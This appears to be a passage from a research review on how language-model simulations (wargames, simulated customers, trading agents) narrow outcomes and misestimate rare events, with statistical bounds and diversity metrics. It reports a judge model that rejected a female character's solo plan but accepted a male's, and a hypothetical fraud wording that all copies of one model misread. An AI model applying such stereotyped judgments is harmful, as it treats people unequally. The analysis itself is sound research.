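An agent may choose an unusual action, but the game master determines whether it takes effect. The game master decides whether the action is possible, whether its success depends on chance, how likely it is to succeed and what follows. Each of these decisions can prevent an unusual course of events.

*CriticaLLM* (2026) describes a game master for tabletop role-playing games in which a separate judge model checks the players' actions. The judge rejected an attempt to shoot an arrow at a ghost because ghosts are not physical beings, although the game was set in a fantasy world. It also rejected a female character's plan to explore a dungeon alone but accepted the same plan from a male character. Although these are individual cases without a measured error rate, they show that a judge can restrict what happens in a game to fit ordinary expectations and stereotypes.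 A game master with the same tendency might reject a mutiny or a leader's sudden resignation as implausible, even though a study of rare outcomes needs such events.

A more routine decision is whether to involve chance at all. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) formalises it for a horror role-playing game. Given the situation C and a player's statement S, the model has to return

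V(C, S) = 1 if the action requires a dice roll, and 0 if it succeeds automatically.

With V = 0, the action cannot fail. Suppose a patrol near a disputed border should have a 4% chance of ending in a shooting. If the game master calls for a roll in only half of the runs and lets the patrol pass safely in the others, a shooting will occur in 2% of runs, even with fair dice.

### Dice rolled in text

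When a language model acting as game master is told to roll a twenty-sided die but has no tool for doing so, it writes a number itself. The sampling software picks the number at random, using probabilities that the model calculates. To imitate a fair die, the model would have to give each of the 20 numbers a probability of exactly 5%, whatever has happened in the story. Training a model to predict human text or earn good ratings doesn't require this. Because the model calculates the probabilities from the whole prompt, they may also differ depending on whether the roll follows a heroic speech or a dull one.

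Sampling settings can narrow the range of outcomes further. If a model gave all 20 numbers almost exactly 5%, and each number were a single token, a top-p setting of 0.9 would exclude the two least likely numbers. In many games a roll of 1 means disaster, and if 1 were excluded, that disaster would never occur, no matter how many times the simulation was run.

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. They asked for 1,000 numbers in a single response, and separately made 1,000 independent requests for one number each. They then tested statistically whether the numbers could have come from the stated distribution. With a single response, the best model passed on 40% of the distributions and the median model on 7%. With independent requests, ten of the 11 models passed on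 none, and the other passed on one. Independent requests are closer to the first roll of a Monte Carlo run, which is made without access to the results of earlier runs.

With 1,000 numbers, the test detects even small deviations, so a failure does not necessarily mean that the draws are badly wrong. Zhao and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the model's numbers would have to move to match the target. The table compares the median distance of the 11 models with that of a program that always gives the same number, the one that minimizes its distance.

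| Requested draw | Median model, 1,000 numbers in one response | Median model, independent requests | Program that always gives the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with probability 70%, otherwise 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Successes in ten even-chance trials | 0.56 | 1.2 | 1.23 |
| Count of events that averages five (Poisson) | 0.62 | 1.0 | 1.75 |

For the first two draws, independent requests to the median model gave results about as far from the target as those of a program with no randomness. The distance also increases when a model's numbers vary but centre on the wrong value, so a large distance does not by itself prove that the numbers vary too little.

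In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues had six models each write 1,000 image descriptions of a person in a coat, with heights that should average 169 cm and have a standard deviation of 10 cm. The models' standard deviations were between 0.9 and 5.6 cm. Under the requested distribution, about one person in 56 is taller than 190 cm. If the most varied model's heights followed a bell curve with the same mean and spread as its output, about one in 2,400 would be. The instructions also asked for 20% Hispanic people, but GPT-4o described none in 1,000 attempts, so stating a percentage in the prompt does not guarantee that any such cases appear.

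*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) notes that models can describe the right probabilities and still draw from them with a large bias. In *Foundation Models as World Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer 1 with a probability of 60%, 80% or 90% and 0 otherwise, 1,000 times each. Both chose the more likely answer too often, although GPT-4 came closer to the requested odds. If a game master has the same bias, an accident that it gives a 10% chance will occur in fewer than 10% of runs.

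Some newer models do better on particular tasks. According to *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2.5 was nearly uniform on one task in English but collapsed completely on the same task in Chinese. Models asked for a whole number between −10 and 10 tended to favour 3, 7 and their negatives. In another test most models came close to uniform, and Qwen 3.6 did so in both languages. Good results with one model, language and range of numbers don't guarantee good results with another. Drawing the number with an ordinary program avoids the problem, but the game master still decides when to roll and what odds to use.

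### Typical events in the record

Each action and ruling becomes part of the text from which the simulation continues. Suppose most runs of the Tyrianan crisis open with talks. The record then describes a negotiation, and the model is likely to continue it with more negotiation. If a border clash hardly ever occurs in the first month, the runs will also rarely include the different events it would have led to in the second. Such shortfalls can multiply over a long game.

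Instructing a game master to add surprises may not break this pattern. When asked for an unusual fruit, Parikh's models often named durian, and a game master may likewise add the same unusual complication in run after run. A single run can then seem eventful even though the runs differ little from one another.

Another of Teo's experiments tested whole interactions by having agents play a game for ten rounds. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group gains if everyone contributes, but each player gains by keeping their own tokens. In the human study that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round. The Qwen agents' average contributions rose at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. None of the 360 combinations of settings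 reproduced the human decline.

Teo attributes the difference to agents that pick a strategy for the type of game and do not revise it as they play. Similarity between the agents may also be a cause. When Teo told the largest model how much the others contributed on average, its own contribution rose by about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each additional token in that average, roughly like that of people who cooperate if others do. Such an agent should cut its contributions once the others do, but in a group of copies, there may be no agent that cuts first. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

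Earlier outputs can also increase variety. In the dice experiments, models did better when they wrote all the numbers in one response, with the earlier numbers in context as they produced each new one. A model can therefore avoid repeating itself within a run. This does not make the runs differ from one another, because each run starts with no record of the others. If every run contains the same varied set of events, the researcher still sees only one course of events.

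### Comparison with expert wargame players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of language models and experts in a crisis game. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played a fictional confrontation between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, each team advised the American president on how to respond and when to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team planned what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, played the same game, with one model simulating a whole team's discussion. The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each configuration.

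Teams could choose among 21 actions over the two moves. How often simulated and human teams chose an action did not differ to a statistically significant degree for 16 actions with GPT-3.5, 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o. The remaining actions showed systematic differences. In the first move, for example, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence of agreement, because frequencies based on 48 human teams are fairly imprecise.

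These action frequencies do not describe trajectories. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the teams mobilise reserves and half open talks. In the first group, every team might do exactly one of the two, while in the second, half the teams do both and half do neither. The frequencies are the same, but the courses of events differ. Lamparth and colleagues came closer to comparing sequences when they calculated how often an aggressive second move followed each kind of first move.

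| Players | Aggressive second move after an aggressive first move | Aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

After a de-escalatory first move, the experts avoided an aggressive second move in 35% of cases, compared with 14% for GPT-4o. The game with GPT-4o therefore had fewer sequences in which a team stayed cautious throughout. But the uncertainty is large, and GPT-4's figure is compatible with the human one. The study measured choices at each move, not final outcomes. The first move did not change the scenario or options in the second, so the study could not test whether the range of events narrows over a long crisis.

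Discussion within a simulated team was very uniform. Players gave short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to discuss to reach agreement. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices and more actions, so the text the model had already written affected its later decisions. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression, while GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts.

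Lamparth and colleagues found that describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no statistically significant difference to the team's choices. But Hogan and Brennen found that two hawkish leaders went to war far more often than two dovish ones. Hogan and Brennen's program prompted each leader separately, whereas Lamparth and colleagues had one model write a whole team's discussion. This difference might explain the contradictory results, but neither study tested it.

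### Comparison with real customers

Companies and researchers use simulated customers to test customer-service agents, and they can compare conversations by whether each one succeeds or fails. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language-model simulators play customers on the same 165 airline and retail tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They measured both whole interactions and final outcomes.

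The simulated customers were more uniform and more cooperative than the human ones. About 29% of human messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. In one return task, a person typed a bare name and postcode, was unsure which order was involved and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o gave its details in full sentences and finished in three turns. Real customers also complained and made accusations more often, while simulated ones tended to suggest alternatives.

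The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Someone who used the most favourable simulator to estimate how often the service fails would get 22.2% instead of 36.4%, which is too low by about two fifths. Four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour produced success rates below the human figure, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following, not to greater realism.

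They also prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did. Its overall similarity to human users fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. This was a small trial of one prompt, so it is weak evidence of what better prompts could achieve.

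Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers can make an agent look worse as well as better. They ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, grouped the tasks into six difficulty levels by the share of successful runs, and selected three tasks from each level. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customers. This study, too, mainly compared final outcomes.

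On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of the simulated runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The simulation underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may result from how Seshadri and colleagues selected them. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the 0% group could have had a true rate above zero even with simulated customers. Selection is less likely to explain the gap on the moderately difficult tasks. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.8% of the time with GPT-4o as the customer, so extra simulated runs would be more likely to raise the 60% figure than to lower it to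 39%. With only three tasks per level, both gaps are uncertain.

The outcome also depended on the customer. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. When only the model playing the customer changed, the success rate on the full set of tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Because the error varies with the customer, the simulator and the difficulty of the task, a researcher cannot correct such estimates by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

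### Comparison with human traders

Market experiments come closer to the events a tail-risk study might look for, because price bubbles arise from the interaction of many traders. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) adapted a laboratory market known for producing bubbles and crashes among people. Participants trade a risky asset whose fundamental value they know. The researchers ran some markets with copies of one model and others with several different models.

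The model traders generally kept the price near the fundamental value and showed only a weak tendency towards bubbles. Large bubbles, a central feature of the human markets, did not appear reliably. The model traders' strategies varied less than people's, but this does not prove that the similarity prevented large bubbles. The traders also behaved more like the rational investors of economics textbooks, which could prevent bubbles even in a group with varied strategies. Henning and colleagues measured both the traders' strategies and the resulting prices, which are final outcomes of a market.

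Wu and colleagues cite other economic simulations in which model agents reproduced the broad market pattern but varied significantly less than human participants. A realistic average price therefore does not show that a simulation can estimate how often prices become extreme.

Bubbles are common in this laboratory design, so their absence is easy to notice. But if an event occurs once in 1,000 real crises, a few hundred runs without it would look normal. None of the human comparisons described here measures how often a tail event occurs in game-master runs against how often it occurs in reality.

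## How narrowed trajectories distort estimates of rare outcomes

When simulated agents vary too little, a simulation underestimates the probability of some rare outcomes and greatly overestimates that of others, depending on what the outcome requires. Small worked examples can show both effects exactly, using probabilities chosen for illustration rather than measured from any model.

### Sampling error and model discrepancy

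Write q for Q(φ) and p for P(φ), the probabilities of an outcome in the simulator and in the target system. If researchers repeated a study of n runs many times, the average squared error of the estimate k/n would be

E[(k/n − p)²] = q(1 − q)/n + (q − p)².

The first term comes from sampling error and shrinks as n grows, while the second comes from the gap between simulator and target and stays the same.

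Statisticians call the difference between a simulator and reality model discrepancy or model inadequacy. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, set out an influential way of dealing with it. People who work with a simulator usually calibrate it, which means adjusting its unknown parameters until the output fits the observations. Kennedy and O'Hagan, who tried their method on data from a radiation release at Tomsk, added a term for the error that remains even with the best-fitting parameters. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, writes an observation z under conditions x as

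z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where η is the simulator with parameters θ, δ is the discrepancy and ε is measurement error. In a wargame, θ would include the wording of the personas and the sampling temperature, and even the best choice of these could leave a discrepancy. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) describes this as the most common situation in practice.

UQ4COVID's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary* quotes Kennedy and O'Hagan's definition, which compares the simulator's output with the mean of the real process. A simulator can match that mean and still get the extremes wrong. For rare events, it is more useful to define a separate discrepancy for each outcome i, as Plumlee and Lam (2017), in *An Uncertainty Quantification Method for Inexact Simulation Models*, do:

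δ(i) = P(i) / Q(i).

If the ratio is 1 for every outcome, the simulator is correct. Plumlee and Lam describe a manufacturer that spent twelve weeks building and tuning a simulation of a production line, then ran it 75 times for each staffing level. The small number of runs caused some error, but comparison with data from the current staffing level showed that the simulation itself was also inaccurate. Running it 7,500 times would have reduced only the error caused by the small number of runs.

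### Three unusual choices in a row

Imagine a crisis that ends in war only if a leader rejects talks, a commander then moves troops forward and an officer then opens fire. Each choice has a probability of 0.3 in reality and 0.1 in the simulator, whatever happened before it. The probabilities of war are

p = 0.3³ = 0.027 and q = 0.1³ = 0.001.

If a war requires three unusual choices, and simulated agents make each one a third as often as real people do, the war will occur in the simulation 27 times less often than it should. If it required five such choices, it would occur 243 times less often than it should.

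With 100 runs, the study will probably contain no war, and the 95% upper limit of about 0.03 still includes the true probability of 0.027. If the researcher does 1,000 runs and one ends in war, which is the expected number, the limit falls to about 0.0047 and excludes the true probability. The larger study therefore supports a wrong conclusion more firmly. Even 110 runs without a war would bring the limit below 0.027, and the simulator has a 90% chance of producing that result. The typical sampling error is already only about 0.003 after 100 runs, while the gap between q and p is 0.026.

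O'Hagan found the same pattern when fitting a wrong model to observations. In his example, a machine turns effort into work at a rate of 0.65 when the effort is small, but friction lowers the rate as effort increases. He fitted a simulator that ignores friction, and is therefore a straight line, to 11 observations at moderate to high effort. The estimated rate was 0.533, with a standard deviation of 0.023. With 91 observations, the estimate was 0.528 and the standard deviation fell to 0.007, so more data made the wrong answer more certain. O'Hagan's extra observations at least described the machine, whereas extra runs of a wargame contain no new information about real crises.

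The gap matters most when someone bases a decision on the estimate. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes simulating an AI system's decision rule many times in scenarios from a "scenario generator" and allowing the rule only if the share of runs that break a constraint stays below a threshold. With a 1% threshold, a rule with the probabilities from the war example would pass with an estimated violation rate of 0.1%, although its real rate is 2.7%. The confidence intervals in Duffey's framework would not prevent this, because they measure sampling error under the chosen generator. By default, they are computed by resampling the observed runs (bootstrapping). If no run contains a violation, no resample does either, and both ends of the interval are zero. Duffey also allows exact intervals for the violation rate, which avoid this particular fault.

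*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) suggests multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, with a larger factor for simulations that are harder to validate. In the war example, a factor of 10 would raise the estimate to 0.01, still well below 0.027. Choosing the right factor would require knowing how cautious the agents are at each step and how many steps the outcome takes. The paper warns against treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, but if the event never occurs in the simulation, the estimate stays at zero whatever the factor.

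### What closeness between the distributions guarantees

A researcher might hope to limit the gap by showing that the simulator distribution is close to the target distribution overall. The usual measure is the total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(τ) − Q(τ)|,

with the sum over all trajectories τ. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any property, so

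|P(φ) − Q(φ)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

This guarantee is useful for common outcomes. If the simulated probability is 0.5 and the distance is 0.05, the real probability lies between 0.45 and 0.55. But if the simulated probability is 0.001, the same distance means the real probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.051, and the upper end is 51 times the estimate.

The bound is of little use for rare events because total variation distance adds up absolute differences in probability, and a rare outcome contributes very little to the sum. For example, a simulator might never produce a disaster whose real probability is 0.001, and make every other trajectory proportionally more likely. Its total variation distance from reality would be only 0.001, but it would be useless for estimating the probability of the disaster because its estimate would always be zero.

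The bound can also be far too loose. If all three choices in the war example come up in every run, there are eight possible sequences of usual and unusual choices, and the distance between the two distributions is 0.386. The bound would then allow the real probability of war to be as high as 0.387, more than 14 times its actual value.

*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) explains that relative entropy, another name for the KL divergence, gives tight bounds for ordinary probabilities. For rare events, the paper turns to the Rényi divergence, which is based on powers of the ratio P(τ)/Q(τ) and so gives more weight to trajectories that the simulator makes much too rare. With the second power, a standard inequality (Cauchy-Schwarz) gives

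P(φ) ≤ √( Q(φ) × Σ P(τ)²/Q(τ) ).

In the war example, the sum is about 3.01, so the real probability can be at most 0.055, only twice the true value. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) derives related bounds on how strongly rare-event probabilities depend on a model's parameters.

To use such a bound, a researcher has to know the ratio P(τ)/Q(τ) or an upper limit on it, and nobody knows P for a standoff between nuclear states. An expert might say that no choice is more than three times as likely in reality as in the simulator. For an outcome that takes three choices, the real probability would then be at most 27 times the simulated one. For ten choices the factor is 59,049, so if the simulated probability is 0.001, the real one could be as high as 1. If sampling settings exclude a trajectory that can really happen, its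 ratio is infinite and gives no bound.

### Correcting the discrepancy with real data

Where real outcomes exist, researchers can estimate the discrepancy and correct for it. Plumlee and Lam combine counts of real and simulated outcomes, and they assume that similar settings of the system have similar discrepancies. This lets data from one staffing level inform predictions for another. They also require that

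Σ δ(i) Q(i) = 1,

so that the corrected probabilities still add up to 1. In the war example the correct ratios are 27 for war and about 0.974 for peace.

The correction is weakest for the rare outcomes that need it most, because the method can find a ratio of 27 only if the real data contain enough wars. Plumlee and Lam recommend initially assuming that every ratio is 1, which means trusting the simulator until data contradict it. On average, fewer than three in 100 real crises of this kind would end in war, and researchers rarely have even ten comparable crises.

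O'Hagan found a similar limit when he added a flexible discrepancy term to the model of the machine. Predictions within the range of the observations became accurate and improved with more data. Predictions for an effort of 6 did not improve, because all the observations came from efforts up to 4. The observations also cannot separate the parameters from the discrepancy, because any parameter values can fit the data perfectly with some choice of discrepancy. A crisis simulation faces both problems. Its makers may have data on ordinary disputes, but a question about nuclear war lies far outside the range of that data.

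*Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) tested several corrections for model discrepancy on synthetic data for a model of electrical activity in cells. The corrections represented uncertainty better, and some improved the predictions. In other cases the best predictions came from ignoring the discrepancy, and every method gave too narrow a range of possible outputs in some parts of the tests. This is discouraging for wargames, which have far less data behind them than cell models do. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020), a review, points out a further difficulty, which is that the discrepancy cannot be assumed to be fixed when reality itself is random.

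### A correct average with a wrong tail

Matching the average behaviour of real people does not guarantee correct tail probabilities. Consider a population in which 10% of people take a reckless step with probability 0.8 whenever they get the chance, and the other 90% do so with probability 0.05. The average is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125.

A simulator in which every agent has a probability of 0.125 reproduces this average exactly. Now let a disaster require three reckless steps by the same person, picked at random from the population. Its probability is

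0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.051

in reality, but only 0.125³ ≈ 0.002 in the simulator, about 26 times too low.

The difference arises because real people who have taken one reckless step are more likely to take another. Of those who take a first step, 64% belong to the reckless tenth, so the probability of a second step is 0.53. After two steps, the probability of a third is 0.77. For the simulated average person, the probability of each step stays at 0.125. A game master or an agent with a good memory could notice the earlier steps in the record, but the simulator would still need agents that become more likely to act recklessly after those steps.

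Whether the simulator errs, and in which direction, depends on the outcome. If the disaster required one reckless step from each of three different people, chosen independently, the real probability would also be 0.125³, so the simulator would only need the correct average. If one reckless step in three chances were enough, the simulator would overestimate the probability, giving 0.33 instead of the real 0.23, because in reality the reckless steps are concentrated among fewer people.

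Data on single decisions cannot reveal the problem, because both populations take a reckless step 12.5% of the time. Comparing means, the most common check in Wu and colleagues' review, could not reveal it either, but data on repeated decisions by the same people could. Simulating both kinds of people, with the correct weight for each group, would remove the error.

### Agents that fail together

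Shared behaviour can also make a tail event look too likely. If ten agents each fail independently with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the same agents always act alike, both chances are 0.1, because either all of them fail or none does.

| Failures among ten agents | Independent agents | Agents that always act alike |
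|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| At least 2 | 0.26 | 0.1 |
| At least 3 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| At least 5 | 0.0016 | 0.1 |
| All 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.1 |

Suppose that ten real officers each have a one-in-ten chance of disobeying an order to hold fire and decide independently, while their simulated counterparts have the same chance but all do the same thing. The simulation would put the risk that at least one officer fires at 10%, when it is really about 65%. It would also overstate the risk that all ten fire by a factor of a billion. The average number of officers who fire is one in both cases, so checking the average would not reveal either error.

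Partial similarity is enough to change the probability of extreme outcomes. If the agents all copy the same decision in 10% of cases and decide independently in the rest, each pair has a correlation of 0.1. Compared with full independence, the chance of at least one failure falls only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.60, but the chance that all ten fail rises from one in ten billion to about one in 100.

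Agents that use the same model tend to fail together when the situation largely determines the model's answer. If each copy draws its own answer to the same prompt and fails 10% of the time in every situation, the failures are independent even though the agents share a model. Suppose instead that the model almost always fails in one situation out of ten and almost never in the other nine. Each copy still fails about 10% of the time overall, but the copies fail together. A researcher who repeats one starting situation would miss this pattern and find a failure rate close to 0 or 1, depending on the situation chosen.

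### Evidence that models share errors

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the first formal model of many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. The algorithm can look like the best choice to each of them, yet its correlated failures can leave society worse off.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, pairs did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models in general, even across different companies and architectures. Replacing one strong model with another may therefore do little to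 remove the errors they share.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which shows the all-or-nothing effect clearly. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, the chance of being rejected by all of them would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. If all firms used identical rankings, it would be 75%. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants were rejected everywhere. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, which random rankings don't account for, so the comparison overstates the effect of shared errors. But in a second version of the market, where each firm could hire only one person, the people who found jobs got better matches with their own preferences when all firms shared a single model.

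*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared mistaken beliefs than they seem, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome and all three models face the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. Some answers may also have leaked into the training data, according to the paper.

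*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that models agree "too much" only relative to some assumption about independence, and that differences in question difficulty can produce agreement by themselves. Suppose two models each answer 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones correctly, half the questions are hard, and the models' errors on any given question are independent. Each model is wrong on 30% of questions overall, so if we ignored difficulty and assumed independence, we would expect both to be wrong on 9%. They are both wrong on about 15%.

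A joint failure affects a tail estimate in the same way whether it comes from a hard situation or from a shared flaw in the models. The cause matters when comparing the simulator with reality, because hard situations also make real people more likely to fail together. For example, ten officers who look at the same false radar signal will not make independent mistakes. The simulated officers are too similar only if their failures are more correlated than real officers' failures would be, and none of these studies measures that for a crisis.

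### When the real system consists of copies of one model

Sometimes the target system is a group of language-model agents. A bank might use one model for all its fraud checks and want to know how often every check will miss the same fraud. The simulation should then reproduce the similarity in the agents' behaviour. Treating the agents as independent would be a mistake, and giving them varied personas that the deployed agents lack could hide the risk that they all miss the same fraud.

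Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of this kind. Five agents built on one base model check transactions for fraud, and criminals find a wording that the base model misreads. All five agents miss the fraud, and their agreement makes the wrong verdict look reliable. Adding more agents built on the same model would not help, because they would share the flaw.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, generalise the point to a "fleet" of agents and prove that a shared model creates a minimum level of loss in the worst cases, however large the fleet. The example of partly similar agents above shows why. If the agents copy a common decision in 10% of cases and that decision fails 10% of the time, the whole fleet fails with a probability of at least 1%, whatever its size. The work is preliminary and its numerical parameters are illustrative, so it establishes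 that such a minimum exists under its assumptions but not how high it is for any real fleet.

Copies of the deployed model improve a simulation only if they also have the deployed configuration. Reid and colleagues warn that rewording a prompt or adding a software tool effectively means testing a different agent. Even with an exact match, the customers, criminals and events the agents deal with come from a simulator. If the simulated criminals never use the wording the base model misreads, all five fraud agents will pass every run, and the estimated probability of a joint failure will be zero.

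## Measuring the diversity and coverage of a set of trajectories

Researchers can measure how narrow a simulation's runs are by counting the distinct trajectories, calculating the distances between them, or comparing them with real cases. All three methods depend on what counts as a difference between two trajectories.

### What makes two trajectories different

A run of a wargame produces several pages of text. To compare runs, a researcher has to reduce each one to a simpler representation, usually an embedding of the text, the sequence of actions, a few hand-chosen features or the final outcome. Suppose the two leaders in the Tyrianan crisis negotiate about trade for ten months in one run and about water rights in another, and both runs end in peace. The runs have different embeddings and action sequences but the same outcome. They may also have the same features, if those are the number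 of brigades at the border and the number of shots fired. A set of 200 such runs can therefore appear to contain 200 different trajectories or only one, depending on the representation.

*Rep2Skill* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) measured how quickly the actions in repeated runs diverge. The runs took place in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which an agent might have to find a mug, wash it and put it away. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, attempted 12 tasks in 84 groups of four runs, and all four runs in a group had the same task and instructions. On the first turn, 35.3% of pairs of runs within a group chose different actions. By turn 10, 98.5% of runs had followed a sequence of actions that no other run in their group shared. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs explored substantially different paths rather than minor variations of one path.

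The 98.5% is weaker evidence of variety than it seems, because two action sequences count as different if they differ in even one action. Suppose an agent chooses at random between two irrelevant cupboards on each of ten turns. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, so in groups of four, 99.7% of runs would be unique even though they differ in nothing that matters. The share of unique runs also falls as the group grows, to 82% in groups of 200.

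Zhang and colleagues did not measure how varied the outcomes were. In some groups, all four runs took different paths and failed. Many of the distinct paths probably ended in failure, since the model solved only 23% of a separate set of ALFWorld tasks without the written advice that the study aimed to improve. A researcher estimating the probability of failure would put all the failed runs in one class.

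Different representations of the same runs can also show different trends. From turn 5 to turn 10, the average distance between the texts rose from 0.658 to 0.728, while the distance between the model's internal states stayed at about 0.15.

Hand-chosen features let the researcher decide which differences count. Fu, Cao and colleagues call such features descriptors in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026). For ALFWorld, one descriptor records the share of actions in each of 15 categories, such as opening or cleaning something, and another records the share of movements to each location. When they added a presence penalty, a sampling setting that makes tokens less likely once the model has used them, the average distance between successful runs fell from 0.0495 to 0.0458 on the action descriptor but rose from 0.0858 to 0.0895 on the location descriptor.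 These changes are small and may be noise, but whether diversity appeared to fall or rise depended on the descriptor.

Both descriptors also ignore the order of events. A crisis in which mobilisation comes before talks has the same shares of actions as one in which it comes after, although the first may be far more dangerous. For the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Fu and colleagues used a descriptor that keeps some of the order by counting pairs of consecutive moves. A wargame descriptor could likewise count how often a troop movement directly follows a failed round of talks.

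### Counting trajectory classes

A trajectory class groups runs that share the features relevant to the question. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, give explicit rules for forming such classes. In a navigation game, they delete turns that cancel each other out, because these leave the agent where it was. In a simulated online shop, the purchased item, the selected options and a simplified version of the route define a class. Two runs that differ only in whether they hyphenate the search for a "blue coated steel end table" belong to the same class, but runs that buy the same item by different routes do not.

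A similar rule for a wargame would ignore a speech that changes nothing in the simulated world. It could also merge different routes to the same ending if the researcher only wants to estimate the probability of war, which requires only the outcomes, but it should keep the routes separate if the researcher wants to find out whether the simulation has missed some of the ways a war can start.

Suppose that 200 runs of a crisis fall into eight classes. A negotiated settlement occurs 150 times, a frozen standoff 30 times and a partition 15 times, while five other courses of events, including a coup and a border war, occur once each. The number of classes, 8, gives a generous impression of the variety, since three quarters of the runs end in the same way. The effective number of equally common classes, used earlier for the time metaphors, takes this into account. If pᵢ is the share of runs in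 class i, a general formula is

Dₐ = ( Σ pᵢᵃ )^(1/(1−a)),

where a larger order a gives more weight to common classes. With a = 0, every class counts fully, and the result is 8. As a approaches 1, the formula approaches the exponential of the entropy,

D₁ = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ).

The entropy in the example is 0.827, so D₁ is about 2.3. With a = 2, the formula becomes the inverse of the sum of squares,

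D₂ = 1 / Σ pᵢ² = 1/0.591 ≈ 1.7.

If the five rare courses of events disappeared and the other three kept their proportions, the plain count would fall from 8 to 3, the entropy-based number from 2.3 to 2.0, and the inverse sum of squares (D₂) from 1.7 to 1.6. The effective numbers describe how concentrated the ordinary runs are, but depend little on the rare ones. If a study reported only D₂, its simulations could lose every unusual ending and the result would hardly change.

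### Estimating what the simulator has yet to show

The courses of events that occurred only once contain information about those that haven't occurred yet. If a simulation still produces new classes at a steady rate, it probably has more to come. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, makes this exact. Let qᵢ be the simulator's probability of class i. After n runs, the expected total probability of all classes that have not appeared is

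Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ.

Let f₁ be the number of classes that have appeared exactly once. Its expected value is Σ nqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by n gives

Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹,

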